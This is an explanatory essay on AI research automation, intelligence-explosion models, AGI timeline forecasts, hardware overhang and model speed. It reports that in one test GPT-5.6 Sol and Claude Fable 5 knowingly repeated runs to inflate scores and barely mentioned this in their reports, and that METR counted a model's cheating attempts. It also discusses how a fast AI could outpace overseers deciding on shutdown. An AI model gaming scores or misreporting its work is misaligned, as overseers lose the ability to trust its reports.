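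A critic in the comments answered that the bottleneck might be the number of experiments on models near the largest size. That number had not grown in the same way, because the largest models had grown too. Researchers might never have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models of GPT-2's size, since those were too weak for the methods to show any effect. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. This might mean training with 1,000 times less computation, a loss that a little over four years of better algorithms would roughly make up for. The critic agreed that this strategy was plausible.

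The thought experiment helps people check whether their expectations are consistent, but it can't replace a measurement. It also assumes that every AI researcher matches the world's best, so, like the speed explosion, it starts with systems well beyond narrow AI.

### Better software on the same chips

New chips take years to design and manufacture, but better algorithms can run on existing chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether progress could keep accelerating through software alone once AI does all the research.

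Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is 1.4, because each doubling takes about 18% less time than the last, but slows down if r is 0.8, because each takes about 19% more.

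Eth and Davidson mostly used estimates of r by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements these figures leave out, they guessed that r for AI software was between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

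The main weakness of these estimates is that computing power grew throughout the periods they cover. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. With a fixed number of chips, r could be considerably lower.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons this might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers with plenty of time could find bugs before an experiment starts and end it as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that small experiments may reveal little about far more advanced systems, which is close to the critic's point about AutomatedCorp.

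### How short a research cycle can get

Training a new system can also take months, however quickly AI researchers work out what to train. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of explosive growth often neglect this delay. He uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once.

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the amount that cycle adds to some measure of ability. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

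- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite number, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit, so that the improvements don't level off.

The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... meets the first condition, but the version with 0.4 years of manufacturing in each cycle does not. Very large improvements can't make up for failing it. If every cycle takes a year, ability might grow far faster than exponentially, but it is still finite after any number of years.

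The first condition is quite hard to meet. If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, the total time has no limit even though the cycles keep getting shorter. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and ability grows without limit even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n. Ord concludes that runaway growth depends more on shortening the cycle than on increasing what each cycle achieves.

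Real cycles vary widely in length. According to Ord, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and redesigning the software around a finished model can take seconds. The shortest cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so repeating them quickly will probably soon stop helping if nothing else changes.

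Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI takes over the research, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. Even so, if AI made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

### More efficiency without more range

Even a true runaway might not produce AGI. Ord points out that many recent models describe an explosion in efficiency, not in intelligence. They calculate the amount of AI labour as

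L = C × A

where C is the computing power available for research and A is the efficiency of the software. If A grows a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many copies of the same researcher, or perhaps the same number at a higher speed. Nothing in the equation gives the copies a new skill.

Ord also considers a system with unlimited effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It would solve many problems, much as universal search would. But he argues that with current designs and training methods, it might still fail in subjects where no clear procedure can rate the answers. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and performance elsewhere might level off. If it did, A could grow to infinity, completing the efficiency explosion, and the system would still not be better than a person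 at everything.

Some measures can make this hard to notice. Suppose an AI's success rate on one kind of task rises from 90% to 99% and then to 100%. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 100 to infinity, even though the AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord makes a similar point about a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI's success rate falls to a set level. Even an infinite score would be little evidence of skills that the tasks don't require.

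An efficiency explosion could still lead to broader AI, because the extra researchers could look for new ways to train it. For this reason, Ord treats models of efficiency as something like a lower bound. But the researchers would have to discover methods that work where existing ones fail, and if one researcher can't do that, adding more copies may not help much.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well current models choose AI research experiments and interpret the results. This skill directly affects the bottleneck, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs less computing time.

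Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The model they tested could describe experiments and read the results but could not write the code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and compared the model with the best human attempt at each.

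A model's score is the human expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time when both reach the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed less than half the experts' computing time, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

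The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout the period with no clear acceleration. The recent jump was therefore mainly in how quickly models reached a good result.

Extra thinking may have replaced some of the experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It became about 1.38 times as efficient, and the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

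Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 final submissions against the published literature. None contained an entirely new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. A 40-hour problem may not allow or require much invention.

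Real research rarely has as clear a score as these problems did. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the scores of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with only four problems the drops were not statistically significant. The best human experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

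The test supplied the problems, so it did not measure the ability to choose what to work on. A separate Anthropic test called TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, comes closer to measuring that ability. Human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time, so it can be hard to tell whether a model that disagrees has poor judgement.

### Inventing a training method

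Epoch AI tested invention more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to develop a new method for the later stages of training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method.

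On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and after Owen and Bye adjusted for this and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A person would have to check such work carefully, which adds to the part of research that AI does not speed up.

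GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but it did not match the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. This suggests that carrying out a new idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how often models would fail at others.

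Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two whole research projects, using questions from unpublished conference papers so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. *Into the Unknown* (2026) also notes that these reviewers graded the work only after it existed, and instead asks researchers to specify beforehand what a good answer must contain.

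*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR likewise concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR also had trouble measuring how long a task the model could complete. It estimated about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

These tests suggest that AI can already speed up coding and the choice of experiments on well-defined problems, but new ideas and trustworthy conclusions still need much human work. If that human work made up only 5% of a project, it would limit the overall speedup to 20 times. But the models are changing quickly. Opus 5.5, which did so well at choosing experiments, was not among those Owen and Bye describe.

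### From AI research to every other skill

An AI that could do all of AI research but no other job would still not be AGI. Many forecasts assume that it would soon develop the other abilities, or build a successor that had them. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The argument is roughly as follows:

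1. AI becomes good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better learning methods can't fix this where the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulations can't produce all the missing data, partly because some of it depends on preferences that people reveal only when they act.
5. AI will therefore have to gain most of its other abilities through use in the real world, which takes time.

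Reed thinks programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no full record of how people did the work. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A chatbot may write convincingly about how to win a board game and still play it badly.

An isolated AI might also mistake higher test scores for real progress. Reed cites evidence that, on a widely used programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. If tests are this unreliable in programming, tests of skills like managing a company or negotiating a treaty may be much worse.

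Some evidence suggests that success on tests doesn't translate directly into success at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Training models on mathematics has also had mixed results, which makes it doubtful that practice in one subject reliably improves all the others.

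The first premise is probably too strong. Language models learned to do many tasks from text that mostly describes the world, and people often learn a new job from a manual and a few weeks of practice. Narrow tools can also create useful new data. A proof checker, for example, lets a model practise on millions of new theorems without any outside customers.

An AI that learns on the job as quickly as a capable person is a harder case for Reed. It wouldn't need every skill before leaving the data centre, because it could learn the missing ones later. Reed answers that researchers can't develop such a learner without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. This seems doubtful, since they could test it on unfamiliar games, invented languages and subjects left out of its training. Good results would be some evidence that it could learn to negotiate, though not a guarantee.

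Even a learner like this would have to wait for some information from the world, such as how patients respond to a new drug. For such questions, a thousandfold speedup in AI research would shorten only the time before the first trial begins.

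## What this means for AGI timelines and safety

If speed were all that AI lacked, the trend in computer hardware would tell us when to expect AGI. Suppose that computing power doubles every D years. Then

years until AGI = D × log₂(power needed / power available)

With a doubling every two years, it takes about 20 years to make up a thousandfold shortfall.

When faster computing could produce AGI depends on what the extra power is used for. No amount of it would make a chess engine general. Universal search would eventually get there, but each doubling of computing power extends the programs it can cover by only one bit. A year's computing now covers 84 bits, so reaching a 1,000-bit program would take another 916 doublings, or about 1,800 years. Simulated evolution would take less time, but still more than 90 years, because Cotra's anchor for it is at least 14 orders of magnitude above the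 largest training runs of 2026.

Training on broad data looks more promising than running narrow AI faster, but it requires good methods and the data itself as well as computing power. Hardware therefore determines only the earliest date AGI could arrive. If a key idea is still missing, it might come that year or thirty years later. If there isn't enough data, the date depends on how quickly AI companies can collect records of real work, which faster chips don't help much with.

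Progress in ideas is also harder to extrapolate than growth in computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that the output of AI patents and publications doubles about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. From 2010 to 2026, those rates would give three times as many patents and publications a year and 256 times as much computing power. A forecaster who extrapolates from publications will therefore expect much slower progress than one who extrapolates from computing power. Neither measures ideas well, since one paper can matter more than thousands of others.

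### Hardware forecasts and Chalmers's objection

In 1993 Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement in hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a workshop in August 1992 where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the hardware of a human brain. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another thought that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as ten billionfold. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would match the brain in 2012 by the first estimate and in 2058 by the second. People who trusted the same trend could therefore disagree by almost half a century because nobody knew how much a brain computes.

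Chalmers lists several other dates. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000. In 1996, Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends and expected a singularity by 2021, though he later abandoned both the estimate and the argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, relying on estimates of when engineers could emulate a whole brain.

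Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor way to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because he saw algorithms as the main obstacle. By his account, nobody in 2010 had come close to finding the right ones. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

As of December 2026, Good's and Yudkowsky's predictions have not come true on time. Vinge's and Kurzweil's still have until 2030, and their dates look much better than Chalmers's. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is the first model to score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, although it scores only 70.3% through the test's standard interface. Zvi Mowshowitz reports these scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, but complains that the model has extreme difficulty working out what a user wants. Whether such a system already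 fulfils Vinge's prediction depends on the definition. Human-level AI before 2040 would no longer surprise many people.

Chalmers's reasoning has held up better than his predicted date. Today's language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017, so someone with a 2026 computer in 2010 would have had nothing comparable to run on it. Vinge partly agreed, expecting the software to take so many false starts that intelligent machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. This is roughly what happened by Hall's estimate that a mind needs 10 to 100 trillion operations a second, since a single H100 chip can perform nearly 1,000 trillion simple operations a second.

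AI researchers think several inputs drove the past decade's progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked how much slower that progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that all five mattered. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. The answers were fairly even across inputs, which Grace and colleagues saw as evidence against the idea that cheap computing dominates. They also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

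Cheap computing also lets researchers test ideas for better algorithms, so the effects of computing and algorithmic progress are hard to separate. Leaving either out of a forecast can still change it a lot. At the recent rates of 3.6-fold annual growth in computing and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, a thousandfold increase in the two combined takes just under three years. A forecast that counted only computing would put it at more than five years.

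### How short-term forecasts have done

Predictions about particular tests are easier to score than predictions about AGI. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these test predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen.

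The first two forecasts below are Todd's own, and both were more optimistic than most at the time:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
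| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual result of 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, but was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. These respondents were predicting only to the end of 2025, which is easier than predicting to the end of 2026.

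Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he half expected it to return to the earlier rate. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects scores to rise by a fixed number of points will be too pessimistic just before they rise sharply.

The acceleration in 2024 is hard to explain with a forecast based on hardware alone, because nothing in the hardware trend changed so abruptly. Much of the acceleration probably came from models learning to reason at length. Todd had correctly predicted that four things would keep driving progress: training on text, reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and software that lets models act as agents. All four can use more computing, but people had to find out how to make each one work.

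Todd and most other forecasters, however, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. A good forecast of what AI can do may therefore poorly predict when it will change most people's lives.

Expert forecasts of more distant dates are unstable. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date for the same question was 2060. When the researchers asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although the two events sound nearly the same.

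### Hardware overhang

If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, when someone has it also affects how fast the first AGI runs. If available computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, there will be about 47 times as much of it if the idea comes three years later. People call this a hardware overhang, meaning that there is more computing power than AGI needs but nobody yet knows how to use it to build AGI. The first AGI could then soon run very fast, or in a great many copies.

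Some people concerned about the dangers of AI have concluded that it would be safer to build it sooner. The argument goes like this:

1. If companies develop AI as quickly as they can, the most intelligent systems will always need a large share of the world's computing power.
2. No single breakthrough could then suddenly produce thousands of copies that think thousands of times faster than people.
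3. Change would come gradually, and society would have time to adapt.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their first objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that used much of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which could soon support a thousand faster and more intelligent AIs. Much improvement is possible, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

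Another objection is that training a model can take far more computing than running it, and once training ends, the same chips can run copies. For example, a model might take 10^26 operations to train over 100 days, have 100 billion active parameters, and need about two operations per parameter for each token. Even if the chips ran the model only a tenth as efficiently as they trained it, they could run more than 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

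Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a rapid series of increasingly intelligent AIs would help people learn to make them safe. Developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, and nobody knows how to make them reliably care about what their designers want. Building more of them sooner doesn't solve that problem. Soares has argued that the necessary research takes serial effort, meaning steps that have to come one after another, so hiring more people can't fully make up for having fewer years.

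The objection about training is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The threshold is more doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the change from chimpanzees to people, which was gradual but quick by evolutionary standards, and it's unclear whether AI research will follow the same pattern. Supporters of building sooner could also reply that society learns from living with weaker systems, even if engineers don't learn how to make stronger ones safe.

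But an early start doesn't keep the amount of hardware fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This shows a practical problem with the argument, though it doesn't refute it, because successful AI products attract money for more chips. More efficient algorithms also add to the surplus. If their efficiency triples each year, the same chips can run 27 times as many copies after three years.

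### How fast language models run now

People read about 240 words a minute, or roughly five tokens a second if a token is three quarters of a word. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces less than one token a second. Even the 50 tokens a second that Erdil calculated for a typical model in 2024 is nearly ten times as fast as a person reads.

Ordinary speeds have not changed much since then. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weights model, at 78.1 tokens a second in August 2026. The same month, however, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. At that top speed, the model writes about 140 times as fast as a person reads and more than 800 times as fast as a person types.

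Some smaller models were already faster. In October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison demonstrated Llama 3.1 70B running at 2,000 tokens a second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. By August 2025, Cerebras could run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at around 3,000 tokens a second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025). The record rose by only half in those ten months. The larger change came in 2026, when what OpenAI then called its most intelligent model began to run at high speed.

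Until then, customers usually had to give up some quality for speed, according to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026). For instance, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark passed 1,000 tokens a second because it was a smaller version of another model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the slower one drew a much better pelican.

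Companies have a strong reason to keep making models faster. An agent calls a model many times, and each call has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) describes speed as a new field of competition between the three companies. Some customers will pay extra for speed. The fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 costs double the normal price, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

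Tokens per second are only a rough measure of how fast a model thinks. A reasoning model may write 30,000 tokens about a problem that a person solves in a minute. At 750 tokens a second, which is 800 times as fast as a typist, the model takes 40 seconds, only 20 seconds less than the person. At standard speed it takes more than nine minutes.

### The first AGI might be slow

The first AGI may well use its computing power for quality instead of speed. A developer whose system is just short of human-level performance can use a larger model, let it reason for longer, or have it make many attempts at each problem. The first system to reach that level would then probably combine all three, which could make it slow and expensive. In 1993, Vinge mentioned a similar machine, human-equivalent but "literally slow" because it ran on weak hardware, though he thought it far-fetched.

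The last gains in a benchmark score can be expensive for current models. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 for about $4,100 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for about $1,500.

If the first AGI is slow, it might not stay slow for long. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year and all the improvement goes into speed, an AGI that starts at a tenth of human speed would match a person's pace in about two years and be a hundred times as fast as a person in a little over six. Serial speed is harder to raise than the total output of many copies, so these gains could take longer. But a move to specialised chips made GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast in a single step. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November, Altman was already recommending an ultrafast version.

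### Time to prepare and time to respond

Safety depends on both when AGI arrives and how fast it runs, because people have less time to respond to a faster system. If AGI arrived in 2028 and worked at human speed, people would have little time to prepare, but they could watch what it did and intervene. If it arrived in 2045 and ran a thousand times as fast, they would have nearly two decades to prepare but perhaps only minutes to respond.

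A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as its supervisors gets 33 days of thinking time during an eight-hour night. If a committee takes a week to decide whether to shut it down, the system gets almost two years. Vinge's example of what he called weak superhumanity was a prisoner who had the same advantage over slow-thinking captors but was no cleverer than a person.

Faster AI research would shorten both kinds of time, even without runaway growth. Ord expects it to speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's deliberations or society's understanding. Abilities would also increase more from one model to the next, leaving fewer chances to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. And if research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead over rivals would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace, which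 might let the first company to get ahead keep its lead.

A policy can help with one kind of time and hurt the other. If governments paused AI research but left chip production alone, AGI would probably arrive later but with a larger hardware overhang. A limit on chips would be more likely to both delay AGI and make it run slower. The pause might still be worthwhile if researchers used the extra years to solve the safety problems. Ord mentions other restrictions, such as limiting how much ability may increase per month and requiring a pause when a system reaches certain levels of ability.

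### A stock market crash at machine speed

Fast systems can do harm without being general. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what people now call the flash crash. The two US market regulators published a joint report that September, and their account is roughly as follows:

1. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
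2. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume.
3. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although prices were falling.
4. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.
5. The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

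The selling program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same investor, handled partly by hand, took more than five hours. The disruption also spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values just before the crash.

Not everyone accepts that this one sale was the main cause. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with software that placed large orders he meant to cancel. Under either explanation, the programs involved could do almost nothing except trade. The pause worked because the exchange had automated it in advance, since no person could have understood the situation and reacted within those 14 seconds.

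Such a pause is much easier to design for a market, where the exchange can stop all trading, than for an AI that acts through many separate companies and websites. OpenAI suggests using Ultrafast to analyse market signals while conditions are still changing, and to diagnose computer failures during an outage. In its own incident work, engineers remain responsible for judgement and for deploying fixes. This keeps a person in charge but makes that person the slowest part of the process, and there will be pressure to remove them once a competitor removes theirs.

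### Measurements that could give warning

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each improvement cycle takes, especially for the main training on text and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If a company cut its main training cycle from six months to six weeks, outsiders might not be able to tell from test scores alone, and they would have much less time to examine each model before the next one began to replace it.

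If a company reported a shorter research cycle, the significance would depend on which cycle it meant. OpenAI says that its researchers often started a batch of experiments in the evening and looked at the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is beginning to let them run and review several batches in a working day. That greatly speeds up one part of the research, but it doesn't mean that a whole new model takes hours instead of months to develop.

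Even accurate reports could not settle whether a runaway had begun. Ord shows that this depends on how the process behaves in the long run, which no finite set of measurements can establish. Suppose some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, ability would grow more than a thousandfold in a year by Ord's formula, even though it would never become infinite in a finite time. For safety, the current pace and any sign that it is rising matter more than whether the curve has a mathematical singularity.

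Companies could also publish the serial speed of their best model and how many copies of it their chips could run. These numbers would show how large an overhang had built up. The speed of the fastest model on the market is less informative, because that model may be small and have modest abilities.

METR's task-length measure, probably the best-known indicator of progress, can't replace any of this. Its tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR says the current version can't measure anything longer. Ord says it may leave out skills such as continuing to learn on the job, learning from few examples, and creativity. The measure is also based on how long a task takes a person, not the model, so a model with a three-hour score might finish a three-hour task in two minutes or two days.
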